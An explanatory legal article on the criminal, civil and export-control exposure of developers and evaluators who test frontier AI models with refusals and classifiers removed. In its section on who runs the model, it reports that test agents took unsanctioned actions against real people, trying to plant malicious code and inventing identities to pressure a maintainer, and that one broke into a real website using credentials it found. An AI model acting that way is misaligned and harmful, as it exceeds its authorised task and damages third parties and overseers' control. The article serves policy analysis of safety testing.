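# Legal liability and export controls when outside testers use AI models without safeguards

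## What is an unmitigated model, and why does testing one raise legal questions?

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, train them to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block what the training misses. Many of these companies also let outside organisations test a model, usually before its release. Some tests measure how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. For those tests, the developer may supply an unmitigated model, which is a version with its refusals, its filters or both removed or reduced so that testers can see its full capability. An outsider who tests such a model is called an evaluator.

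Testing an unmitigated model raises legal difficulties because the evaluator deliberately asks for dangerous help and may well get it. The result is hazardous output, meaning text, code or an action that could help cause serious harm. Legislatures wrote the laws on weapons information, computer intrusion and exports with other conduct in mind, and few of those laws mention safety testing. US law matters most here because most frontier developers are American, but some evaluators are foreign companies or governments, and American evaluators employ foreign staff.

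### What the developer takes away

A released model usually has two layers of protection. The first is built into the model during post-training, the stage after it has learned from large amounts of text, when the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. The second is a set of classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block those that look hazardous. A developer can switch off a classifier for a single customer, but to remove the trained refusals it has to produce a different version of the model, which evaluators and developers call "helpful-only" or "railfree". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines helpful-only models as models that answer any request, even a harmful one, and attributes this behaviour to special post-training.

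"Unmitigated" covers both the helpful-only version of a model and the ordinary version with its classifiers off, and the two can behave very differently. SecureBio, an evaluator that specialises in biological risk, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a task that measured whether a model could get around the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. The launch candidate refused outright, while the railfree variant scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. OpenAI had turned off its biological content filters for the assessment, so the launch candidate presumably refused because of its training.

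If SecureBio had tested only the launch candidate, it would have recorded a refusal for that task. A refusal does not show whether the model is unable to do the task or can do it better than any earlier model. When SecureBio later tested the biological safeguards on the released GPT-5.6 Sol, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers on that test refuse over 90%. Users who get past the safeguards can use the underlying capability, so a developer needs to know what the model can do before deciding whether to release it.

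Evaluators could try to break the safeguards themselves. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists this among its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). But the work is slow, its success depends on the attacker's skill, and evaluators have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), reports that UK AISI and another evaluator had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI therefore asked developers for a helpful-only version, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and access to fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own examples).

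*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, says only that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful", and that assessors who receive one should give sufficient security guarantees. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets a firmer expectation. According to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, its signatories commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, including to unmitigated versions where appropriate. An American developer that has signed the Code may therefore be expected in Europe to share the same version that raises legal concerns for it in the United States.

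### Who takes part

The developer trains the model, decides which safeguards to remove and chooses who gets the result. The tester is often a private evaluator. Hurel and colleagues name METR, which measures how far models can carry out substantial tasks on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend; and Irregular, which focuses on cybersecurity. These organisations usually work under contract, and OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline payment.

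Each person who tests a model can commit an offence in their own right, so their organisation's contract does not settle their legal position. An evaluator's employees type the prompts and read the answers, and the evaluator may also bring in subcontractors with rare expertise. Sometimes the developer recruits individuals directly. When OpenAI assessed ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it invited a panel of subject-matter experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. Each tester's nationality also matters a great deal in export law.

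The remaining group is government institutes. Besides UK AISI, the most important is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers "frequently provide" it with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. Staff from other parts of the government may take part in the evaluations.

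### Who runs the model and who keeps the records

Legal responsibility often depends on who could have prevented a harm and who transferred what to whom. Both depend on where the model runs. An evaluator can send queries to the developer's servers, hold a copy of the model on its own machines, or work at a site that the developer or a government controls.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who runs the tools it acts through | Who holds the records |
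|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | Developer | Usually the evaluator | Both, unless the developer has agreed to keep none |
| Copy on the evaluator's machines | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| Developer's site | Developer | Developer | Developer, which decides what the evaluator may take away |
| Government site | Government body if it holds a copy, otherwise the developer | Government body | Government body, which may classify them |

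Remote access is the developer's safest way to protect its property, because the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, in effect the model itself) stay on its servers. Charnock and colleagues point out that even deep inspection doesn't require the weights to leave, since a developer can expose parts of the model's internal workings through a remote interface or have evaluators come to its premises. Putting a copy on the evaluator's machines gives the evaluator the most freedom but leaves the developer least able to see what happens.

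An evaluator has good reason to keep its questions from the developer, which might otherwise train its next model on them. UK AISI mentions non-logging guarantees as a way to protect the integrity of its tests, and OpenAI offers "zero-data retention where needed". But a developer that keeps no logs will lack its own evidence if someone later asks what the model produced, who saw it and whether anyone at the developer could have known.

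Remote access also splits control between the developer and the evaluator. Modern models work as agents, writing commands that a computer carries out. The developer may run the model while the evaluator runs the computer, connects it to the internet and writes the model's instructions. Two incidents from July 2026 show what can happen when control is split this way.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. The developers' cyber classifiers were off, and the agents had open internet access so that they could fetch tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer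 refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. The institute ran the exercise in its own research environment. Its security team noticed the unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff then reviewed the transcripts. According to OpenAI (2026), UK AISI told the company about the incident on 3 August.

The same OpenAI post describes a case at Irregular, where OpenAI's models were searching for hidden information in a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because Irregular had misconfigured the environment. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Here too the evaluator controlled the part of the system that failed, although OpenAI had supplied the model and agreed to the reduced safeguards.

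Biological testing usually produces text, which stays with the testers unless someone leaks it. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its external filters off, occasionally gave answers containing information that could be dangerous, such as which viral mutations might make a pandemic more likely. UK AISI has worked with comparable material. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) records that from May 2025 the institute had helpful-only variants and prototypes of the safeguards, and could disable some protections while it attacked others. No third party suffers a loss when a virologist reads such an answer in an office, so the legal question is whether anyone was allowed to produce it or pass it on.

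### Criminal, civil and regulatory exposure

Criminal liability means the state can prosecute, and a conviction can lead to prison or a fine. For serious offences, prosecutors must usually prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused had a guilty state of mind, such as intending to cause harm or knowing that someone else intended to. An honest evaluator's purpose is therefore a large part of its defence, though how much it helps depends on the wording of each offence.

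Civil liability means that an injured person can sue for compensation. It usually depends on fault, most commonly negligence. To prove negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused the damage. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to show carelessness. American courts impose it for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and in part for defective products.

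If the owner of the website in the Irregular case sued for negligence, the claim would centre on the misconfigured network, and Irregular could argue that it had taken reasonable precautions. That argument would not help under strict liability, because the owner would only have to prove that the test fell within a strict-liability category and caused the loss. It is unsettled whether any court would put AI testing in such a category.

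Under export law, agencies can impose civil penalties even when no one was harmed and the exporter did not know that a licence was necessary. In that sense, civil liability is strict here too. Wilful violations are crimes. This combination is awkward for a careful evaluator with good intentions, which count most in criminal law and least in the civil enforcement of export rules.

### The export terms

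Two sets of American rules matter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are stricter and cover military items and related technical data. Both sets of rules require a licence to share controlled technical information ("technology" under the EAR, "technical data" under the ITAR) with at least some recipients.

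An export in this sense need not cross a border. If someone in the United States releases controlled technical information to a foreign person there, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. The term also covers organisations not established in the United States. Suppose an evaluator in Boston employs a Canadian biologist on a work visa, and an unmitigated model gives her an answer containing controlled technology. If that answer counts as a release, it is a deemed export to Canada. If an answer goes to UK AISI's staff in London, the question is whether it is an ordinary export. Sending them a copy of the model would be a further transfer that needs its own analysis.

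### Whose exposure?

A developer's legal exposure comes from supplying the unmitigated model. It made that version, knew what it was for and chose the recipient, and in a remote test its servers send out every answer. The evaluator is exposed through its use of the model, because it chose the prompts, connected the tools and stores the results. Their exposure from a single event can differ sharply. In the Irregular case, the evaluator's configuration error is the obvious ground for a claim, while a claimant against OpenAI would need a separate argument about what OpenAI should have checked before it lowered the safeguards.

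The developer can also take action against evaluators. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require evaluators to get written approval before publishing work based on them. An evaluator who publishes without approval risks a claim for breach of contract. Researchers who test a public product without any agreement can be banned, because persistent requests for dangerous material look like misuse. For its work with UK AISI, OpenAI had to disable the system that bans accounts.

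A developer can remove this last fear by promising not to sue or ban good-faith testers, but that promise would not bind prosecutors, BIS or third parties harmed by the test. In UK AISI's exercise, some of the agents acted on GitHub, a code-hosting service. GitHub confirmed to UK AISI that the agents' conduct had violated its terms of service, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have waived those terms on GitHub's behalf.

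## What have developers said about the legal risk, and does it limit testing?

OpenAI has asked the US government for some of the protection that a contract between a developer and an evaluator cannot give. In a letter of 27 October 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that federal regulations can impede safe AI development. He asked the office to have the relevant departments issue "exemptions, authorizations, or clarifications" for safety testing. Most of the eleven-page letter is about electricity, factories and workforce training, but the page or so of requests about testing is specific enough to show which laws worried OpenAI.

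### OpenAI's requests

The first request was about exports in CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) work and other sensitive domains. Lehane asked BIS and DDTC, the two agencies that run US export controls, either to grant general authorizations or to confirm that companies need no such authorization. A general authorization would permit a whole class of exports and deemed exports without a separate licence for each. The request for confirmation suggests that OpenAI was unsure whether the export rules applied to its safety work.

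He gave delay as his reason, writing that companies should be able to test with vetted people without a "lengthy license approval process". He did not say how long a licence takes, and he named no test that OpenAI had cancelled or postponed while waiting for one.

The request also covers more than outside evaluators. Deemed exports can involve a developer's own foreign employees, and "vetted personnel" includes those employees as well as contractors. OpenAI would therefore still face some of the export-control risk even without outside testing.

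Lehane separately asked the Justice Department to give "responsible AI companies" immunity for child-safety red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can itself be a crime. The companies would have to work under strict containment and have their protocols cleared by the department's Child Exploitation and Obscenity Section or a reputable body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Because he requested immunity for AI companies, a private evaluator running the same test under contract might not be covered.

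The third proposal was for Congress to give liability protections to companies that partner with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The letter's one example is preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the security and safety of frontier models. This would free a partner from those state laws across its whole business, including for products it has already released. It might do little for a developer whose model damages someone's website during a test, because the owner would probably sue under general negligence law. Lehane also wanted to exempt sensitive technical data that companies volunteer to CAISI from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, though this concerns secrecy more than liability.

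He did not ask in the letter specifically for protection from civil suits over weapons information that a model produces in a test. Part of the reason is that he was writing to a White House office, which can direct federal agencies but cannot abolish claims under state law. That cannot be the whole reason, because he was willing to ask for legislation on behalf of CAISI's partners. OpenAI may have thought such suits unlikely, or expected contracts and insurance to deal with them. Either way, the letter is poor evidence that fear of civil suits was holding up OpenAI's tests in 2025, and much better evidence that the company was worried about export licences.

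### Other explanations for limited access

Research on outside access puts less emphasis on the law than OpenAI's letter does. Hurel and colleagues examine secure access, and Charnock and colleagues examine types of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of private auditors. Staff of the evaluators METR and Apollo Research co-wrote it, although their employers do not necessarily endorse it. All three groups drew on documents, expert discussion or their own experience, and none surveyed developers about why they refuse access.

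| Study | Evidence | Barriers with most weight | Where the law comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurel and colleagues | Three workshops and individual consultations, with 39 experts in all | Theft of intellectual property, tampering with the model | Liability waivers and safe harbors, as one contractual control among many |
| Charnock and colleagues | Public evaluation reports, literature and expert discussions | Security, the developer's staff capacity | Confidentiality agreements and rules of engagement, as safeguards for the developer |
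| Brundage and colleagues | Literature and the authors' direct experience | Time and resources | Export limits on what foreign nationals may see, auditors' own liability |

People from frontier developers took part in the workshops, so the results include some of the views of companies other than OpenAI, though without attributing them to any company. But Hurel and colleagues convened the workshops, with Google's support, to map security risks, and left government testers out of scope. People at a security workshop will mostly talk about security, so the limited discussion of law is weaker evidence of developers' motives than it first appears.

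The worry about security has a basis. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and that the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Concern about the weights has less force when they stay on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues class remote queries to a helpful-only model as black-box access, in which the evaluator sees the model's outputs but not its internals. Hurel and colleagues rate query access among the least risky kinds of access overall. If a developer lets an evaluator query the ordinary version of an unreleased model but not the helpful-only version, concern about the weights cannot explain the difference, because they are equally safe in both cases.

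A helpful-only model gives answers that it would otherwise have withheld. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack, and they count reputational damage among the risks if concerning behaviour becomes public. The additional answers also increase legal exposure. A developer's refusal to supply a helpful-only model is therefore consistent with fear of misuse, bad publicity or the law, and an outsider cannot tell which was the reason.

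The effect of limited staff time is easier to separate from that of legal risk. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. An answer that needs an export licence needs one whether the model gives it on the first day of testing or the twentieth. Legal risk therefore gives a developer little reason to cut testing from four weeks to one. A developer has more reason to do so to meet a release date or to reduce the time employees spend supervising outsiders.

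Brundage and colleagues go further and suggest that time and resources may be the most significant barrier to rigorous assessment. Evaluators have a fraction of the developers' computing budgets and staff, and they face very low query limits and models that change mid-test. However, this judgement is about the quality of tests that took place, so it doesn't cover any tests that a company's lawyers prevented.

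### The evaluator's own fears

Legal risk can also lead evaluators to test less. Auditors typically have far less capital than developers, and Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor may face liability out of proportion to its fees. They loosely estimate that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, far less than a large developer could claim in damages. An auditor may therefore rationally decline to examine the riskiest systems, where independent testing is most useful.

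Their example of such a claim is a lawsuit by the developer over an auditor's good-faith findings that hurt the developer's products or share price. It does not involve weapons information. Like the fear of account bans, this fear would largely disappear if the developer made a binding promise not to take action against the auditor. Export law is different because both the developer and the auditor depend on the government.

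The argument about auditors concerns incentives, and its strength depends on how likely auditors think a lawsuit is. But if the risk keeps them from asking for the unmitigated model, a study of developers alone would miss the effect, because developers would have no requests to refuse.

### Is the law a pretext?

Developers may cite a legal obstacle such as a licence requirement because it sounds better than wanting to protect trade secrets or avoid an embarrassing finding. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because developers and evaluators negotiate each contract separately and keep the terms confidential. Brundage and colleagues add that some companies, such as Google DeepMind, do not usually disclose who tests their models.

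Differences between companies support the suspicion. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found some major developers embraced transparency while others gave outsiders almost no access to non-public models. American developers work under the same export rules, so if those rules decided who got access, the companies would probably behave more alike. This evidence is not conclusive, because it is unclear how the rules apply to AI testing, and a cautious legal department can read them more broadly than a bold one.

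Lehane's request for an export authorization in OpenAI's letter looks sincere. The authorization would cover safety work and give OpenAI few benefits beyond the freedom to do more of it. A company using export law as an excuse to limit testing would also gain little by publicly asking the government to remove that excuse. Preemption of state law deserves more suspicion as a testing measure, because it would benefit a company whatever it thought of outside evaluators.

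Export law has also interrupted access to frontier models in one case. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US letter that required a licence before any export of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person worldwide. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, particularly those who worked legally in the United States but were not US nationals, so it disabled the models for everyone.

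That letter covered the models themselves and the interruption affected ordinary users, whereas Lehane was asking about safety work in sensitive domains. But a developer that wants to admit an evaluator with an international staff has to do the same sorting, and do it quickly. If evaluators get a week before release, a licence procedure that takes a month has the same result as a refusal, even if the agency eventually approves the licence. This is the strongest reason to take OpenAI's complaint about delay seriously, although the letter gives no figures for it.

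### The tests that went ahead

Developers have nonetheless supplied unmitigated models under the existing law. UK AISI, a foreign government's institute, had OpenAI's helpful-only variants five months before the company wrote to the White House. SecureBio and CAISI have also received unmitigated models. Brundage and colleagues, describing practice up to the end of 2025, also report that outside evaluators had received helpful-only variants.

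So the law has not prevented this kind of testing, even across borders, but the examples don't rule out legal difficulties with the transfers. OpenAI may have obtained a licence for its work with UK AISI, kept controlled subjects out of the tests, or concluded that no licence requirement applied. Each possibility would have different implications for an evaluator with less access to government lawyers than a state institute has.

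Completed tests are also a biased sample, because evaluators publish reports on the models they received, and a proposal that failed at the legal stage usually produces no report. None of the three studies measures how often legal advice has stopped, delayed or narrowed a test. To estimate this, a researcher would have to ask evaluators what they requested and developers what they turned down, and learn the reasons on both sides. Such a survey would be difficult because the contracts are confidential.

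Tests that developers narrowed because of legal risk would be the hardest to count. A developer worried about deemed exports can run a biological evaluation but admit only US citizens and permanent residents as testers. The published report would describe a test of a model without safeguards, and readers would have no way of knowing that, for example, the best-qualified virologist was excluded because she was Canadian.

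## Can it be a crime to make a model produce weapons information in a test?

Under most US laws on weapons information, an honest tester of a model without safeguards commits no crime, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the tester intended to help with a violent crime or knew that someone else was planning one. Testing is harder for nuclear weapons information, some of which federal law restricts no matter who produced it, and for sexual images of children, which can be a crime to possess whatever the reason.

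The main federal weapons offences are in title 18 of the U.S. Code and in the Atomic Energy Act (title 42). The table shows how each offence would apply to a good-faith test that produces only text.

| Provision | Forbidden act | Mental state | Maximum penalty | Does the test meet the elements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Teaching or distributing information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Intent that it serve a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient intends one | 20 years | No |
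| 18 U.S.C. 175(a) | Making, acquiring, transferring or possessing a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or helping a state or organisation to do so | Knowledge, with a purpose that is not peaceful | Life | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 229 | Making, acquiring, possessing or using a chemical weapon, or assisting anyone to do so | Knowledge | Any term of years; death or life imprisonment if someone dies | No |
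| 18 U.S.C. 2339A | Providing support, including expert advice, for listed terrorism and weapons offences | Knowledge or intent that it will serve such an offence | 15 years; life if someone dies | No |
| 42 U.S.C. 2274(a) | Communicating restricted nuclear information | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life | No |
| 42 U.S.C. 2274(b) | The same | Reason to believe that someone will use it in that way | 10 years | Unlikely, but less clear if the tester is a foreign government |
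| 42 U.S.C. 2277 | Disclosing restricted nuclear information to an unauthorised person, if the discloser is or was a federal employee, contractor or licensee | Knowledge or reason to believe that the information is restricted | $12,500 fine | Possibly |

### Teaching and distributing

Section 842(p) of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title is the offence closest to what a model does when it answers a dangerous question. It covers anyone who distributes information "by any means", even partial information, about making or using a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose servers send a tester instructions for a weapon has probably distributed information in this sense. *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), a legal analysis by the Congressional Research Service, concludes that the offence covers distribution over the internet and explains that "any person" includes companies but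 not the government. An organisation that commits the offence faces a fine of up to $500,000.

The case against a tester fails because the required mental state is missing. A prosecutor must prove either that the defendant intended the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or that the defendant gave it to someone while knowing that this person intended such a crime. A crime of violence is broadly one that involves physical force against people or property. A developer that supplies a model for measurement does not intend such a crime and does not know of any evaluator's intent to commit one.

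The history of the offence clarifies the second alternative. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online. The Senate then passed a version that would have punished anyone who shared such information knowing that it would be used for a federal crime. That version did not become law, and the one Congress enacted in 1999 requires knowledge of what the particular recipient intends. A developer may well expect that somebody will misuse its models, but that general expectation does not amount to knowledge of what a particular evaluator intends.

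Testers sometimes pose as criminals to see how a model responds, so their prompts may state a violent purpose. The prompts would look incriminating in a log, but the tester has no such purpose and the developer knows the conversation is a test. A test plan written before the session would be good evidence of this.

If the developer learns during the test that someone at the evaluator has been talking seriously about an attack, and keeps the access open, a prosecutor could argue that it now has the necessary knowledge. American courts also treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspect it and deliberately avoid confirming it. A developer that agrees to keep no logs to protect the integrity of a test does not meet that standard as long as it has no such suspicion, but the developer would be unwise to rely on the agreement after a warning.

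### Biological and chemical weapons

Section 175 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), applies to biological agents, toxins and the systems that deliver them, which are all physical things. Storing a written protocol, however detailed, is therefore not possession of a biological weapon. The main offence had the same wording in January 2026.

The offence also depends on purpose. An agent counts as "for use as a weapon" if someone has it for anything other than "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". Congress added a note that it did not intend the act to restrict peaceful scientific research. Testing whether a model could help a terrorist, so that its developer can prevent this, is a protective purpose on any ordinary reading.

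This protection is weaker when a test involves laboratory work. Some studies of AI and biological risk have people attempt such work with a model's help, because a good written answer does not prove that a novice could follow it. A separate part of section 175 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Section 175b covers "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins that federal regulators list. Anyone who knowingly possesses one without the required registration faces up to five years in prison, even if the research is in good faith. A similar problem could arise without a planned experiment if a model acting autonomously placed a real order and a select agent arrived.

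Section 229 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited activities*, has broader language about helping others, making it a crime to knowingly "assist or induce, in any way" another person to make or use a chemical weapon. Text is not itself a chemical weapon, because the Code's *Definitions* list only toxic chemicals, munitions and equipment, so producing it could violate the section only as assistance to someone else. If nobody in or around the test is trying to obtain a chemical weapon, the assistance provision does not apply, because there is no one to assist.

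A prosecutor might argue that the model itself is the assistance, since it could help a future criminal. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) considers this argument for public releases under the biological and chemical weapons statutes and calls it a novel use of the law. Past cases have typically concerned people who actually or supposedly possessed the weapons or agents, and it is unclear whether courts would accept that a developer "knowingly" assists a weapon-maker by creating a model with many uses. The argument is even weaker for a closed test, because a developer that gives access to a few vetted people has less reason to expect misuse than one that gives it to the public.

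The Supreme Court has also read section 229 narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the defendant had used chemicals in an amateur attempt to injure her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. The court held that she had not violated the section, because it is about acts such as war, assassination and terrorism. Since the section did not cover an actual chemical injury, a court is unlikely to apply it to a safety test.

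The Attorney General can also sue for a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation of section 229. The government must still prove the same elements, but only by a preponderance of the evidence, which is a lower standard than in a criminal case. A tester who did not know of a weapons plot would still have a defence.

### Material support

Liability under Section 2339A depends almost entirely on the defendant's mental state, because a model's answer easily fits the section's definition of support. According to the U.S. Code, support includes intangible property, services, training in a specific skill (as opposed to general knowledge), and "expert advice or assistance", which means advice based on scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. The crimes being supported can include the biological and chemical weapons offences.

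The provider must know or intend that the support will be used in preparing or carrying out one of those crimes. Doyle (2023), in *Terrorist Material Support*, counts the material support statutes among the most frequently prosecuted federal anti-terrorism laws. Prosecutors are therefore willing to use them, but how often they do so is a poor guide to an honest evaluator's risk, because the evaluator lacks that knowledge or intent.

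A related offence, section 2339B, requires less knowledge. Someone who knowingly supports a foreign terrorist organisation commits it if they know that the US government has designated the organisation or that it engages in terrorism, even if they don't know of a planned attack. This would matter to a tester only if such an organisation were somehow receiving the model or its output, which is one reason to check who the evaluator's staff and subcontractors are.

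### Why nuclear information is harder

The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons according to its subject. The Act's term for this information is Restricted Data, which Bullock and colleagues summarise as including all data on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". Restricted Data is often called "born secret" because, unlike most government secrets, it doesn't need an official to classify it. It is restricted from the moment it exists until the government removes it from the category.

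This definition applies whether a government physicist, a student or a model produced the information. Bullock and colleagues think a sufficiently advanced model might be able to produce Restricted Data by drawing inferences from public sources. If so, a correct and detailed answer about weapon design could be Restricted Data even if the developer never had access to a secret document and no official has seen the answer.

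The government took a similar view of a human author in 1979, when it asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design. The author had compiled the information from public sources. The district court granted an injunction, but the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled. The case is weak authority for punishing a tester because it produced only a trial court's order against publication, and no one was prosecuted. It does show that a court may block publication even when the author used only public sources. It appears to be an open question whether the same reasoning applies to text produced by a model.

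Even if an answer is Restricted Data, producing it is not automatically a crime. Section 2274 of the U.S. Code, *Communication of Restricted Data*, punishes people who pass the information on. It applies to anyone who has the information "lawfully or unlawfully", so a developer that obtained the answer lawfully can still be liable. The more serious offence requires intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation. The lesser offence requires only "reason to believe" that the data will be used in one of those ways, which is easier to prove than knowledge because a prosecutor can rely on what the defendant should have realised.

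A developer that sends answers to an American evaluator with secure systems would normally have no reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States or to give an advantage to a foreign nation. The section's wording gives less protection when the tester is UK AISI, because the United Kingdom is a foreign nation and the section makes no exception for allies. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read a similar phrase in the Espionage Act as making no distinction between friends and enemies. A developer could answer that the institute uses the data to judge a model, which gives the United Kingdom no advantage as a nuclear power. This is a good argument and a prosecution is hard to imagine, but a cautious lawyer would still want the US government's agreement before the test.

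A good purpose offers the least protection under section 2277, the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, because the offence does not require anyone to intend or expect harm. The section applies to current and former federal employees, federal agencies' contractors and those contractors' employees. They commit the offence if they knowingly communicate Restricted Data to an unauthorised person while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data. Read literally, the section covers a developer that sells its models to a federal agency, or an evaluator that holds a federal contract. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title sets the maximum fine at $12,500, which is trivial for a large company, but a conviction could threaten its other government work.

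Liability would depend largely on whether the people involved had reason to think an answer was Restricted Data. A private evaluator usually can't compare the answer with classified information, so it may be unable to tell whether a design would work or whether the government has already declassified it. The evaluator also can't grade an answer without knowing the correct one. It can limit the test to questions whose answers the government has released, which would be safer but would not show whether the model can go beyond public information.

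Publishing the results would be riskier than running the test. During the test, only a few people see the model's answers, and the developer can restrict who has access. A published report that quoted the answers would also reach foreign governments, and the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction before anyone is charged with a crime. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing scores without the answers.

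### Images of child sexual abuse

Some laws criminalise the material itself. Section 2252A of title 18 makes it a crime to knowingly possess what federal law calls child pornography, with a usual maximum sentence of 10 years for a first offence. The definition includes computer-generated images indistinguishable from pictures of a real minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. Section 1466A covers obscene images of child sexual abuse more broadly, including drawings, even if the child does not exist.

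The requirement that a defendant act "knowingly" gives a tester little protection here. The prosecution has to show that the defendant knew what the material was, but not that they meant to harm anyone. A tester who prompts an image model to see whether it will produce such material knows what the resulting images are. The developer may also possess the images if they remain on its servers. The tester may still face legal risk if the model refuses, because attempting these offences is also a crime.

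Federal law provides a defence to a possession charge, but it is too narrow for systematic testing. It applies only if the defendant had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. A useful test might need hundreds of attempts, stored results and a second person to check them.

A tester's good purpose usually defeats a charge over weapons information, but a tester who produces abuse images needs a prosecutor's promise not to bring charges or a change in the law. This may explain why Lehane, in his letter to the White House, proposed that the Justice Department grant immunity for child-safety testing but proposed none for weapons testing. Federal immunity would not fully protect testers, because the states have their own offences and the Justice Department cannot bind state prosecutors.

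Testers can look for indirect evidence instead. They might check whether a model will produce sexual images of adults and, separately, whether it can depict children in ordinary scenes. This avoids creating illegal material, but it doesn't show whether the model's safeguards would stop someone from combining the two.

### Section 58 in the United Kingdom

British terrorism law is stricter about weapons information than the American statutes are, but it makes more allowance for good purposes than the law on abuse images does. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019, the offence has also covered viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

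In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that the prosecution must prove that the defendant had the record and knew what kind of information it contained. It does not have to prove a terrorist purpose. A tester who saves a model's instructions for a weapon could therefore meet the basic elements of the offence. An American tester who only receives and saves the same answer does not violate section 842(p), because that section punishes teaching and distribution.

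A British tester can raise a defence of reasonable excuse. The act lists academic research and journalism as examples, but other excuses can qualify. Once the defendant produces enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Safety testing under contract for a developer or a government looks like a strong excuse, though a commercial evaluator may not be doing "academic" research. The excuse would be much harder to maintain for someone who keeps the material at home after the project ends or shows it to friends.

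It also matters more in Britain whether the employer has recorded who may hold the material, why and for how long. A tester there may have to produce evidence of an innocent purpose, whereas in the United States a prosecutor has to find evidence of a criminal one.

### A biologist obtains a pathogen protocol

Suppose a developer in the United States gives an American evaluator remote access to a model without safeguards. The evaluator hires a biologist under contract. In a planned test, she obtains a protocol for a dangerous pathogen from the model, stores it on the evaluator's system and shows it to a colleague on the project. Nobody obtains any biological material.

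The developer faces the least criminal risk. It may have distributed weapons information when its servers sent the answer, but it did not intend a violent crime and did not know of anyone who did. It has not handled a biological agent. Its risk would be higher if it had ignored a credible warning about the biologist. Even then, a prosecutor would have to show that the biologist intended a crime and that the developer knew this or deliberately avoided finding out.

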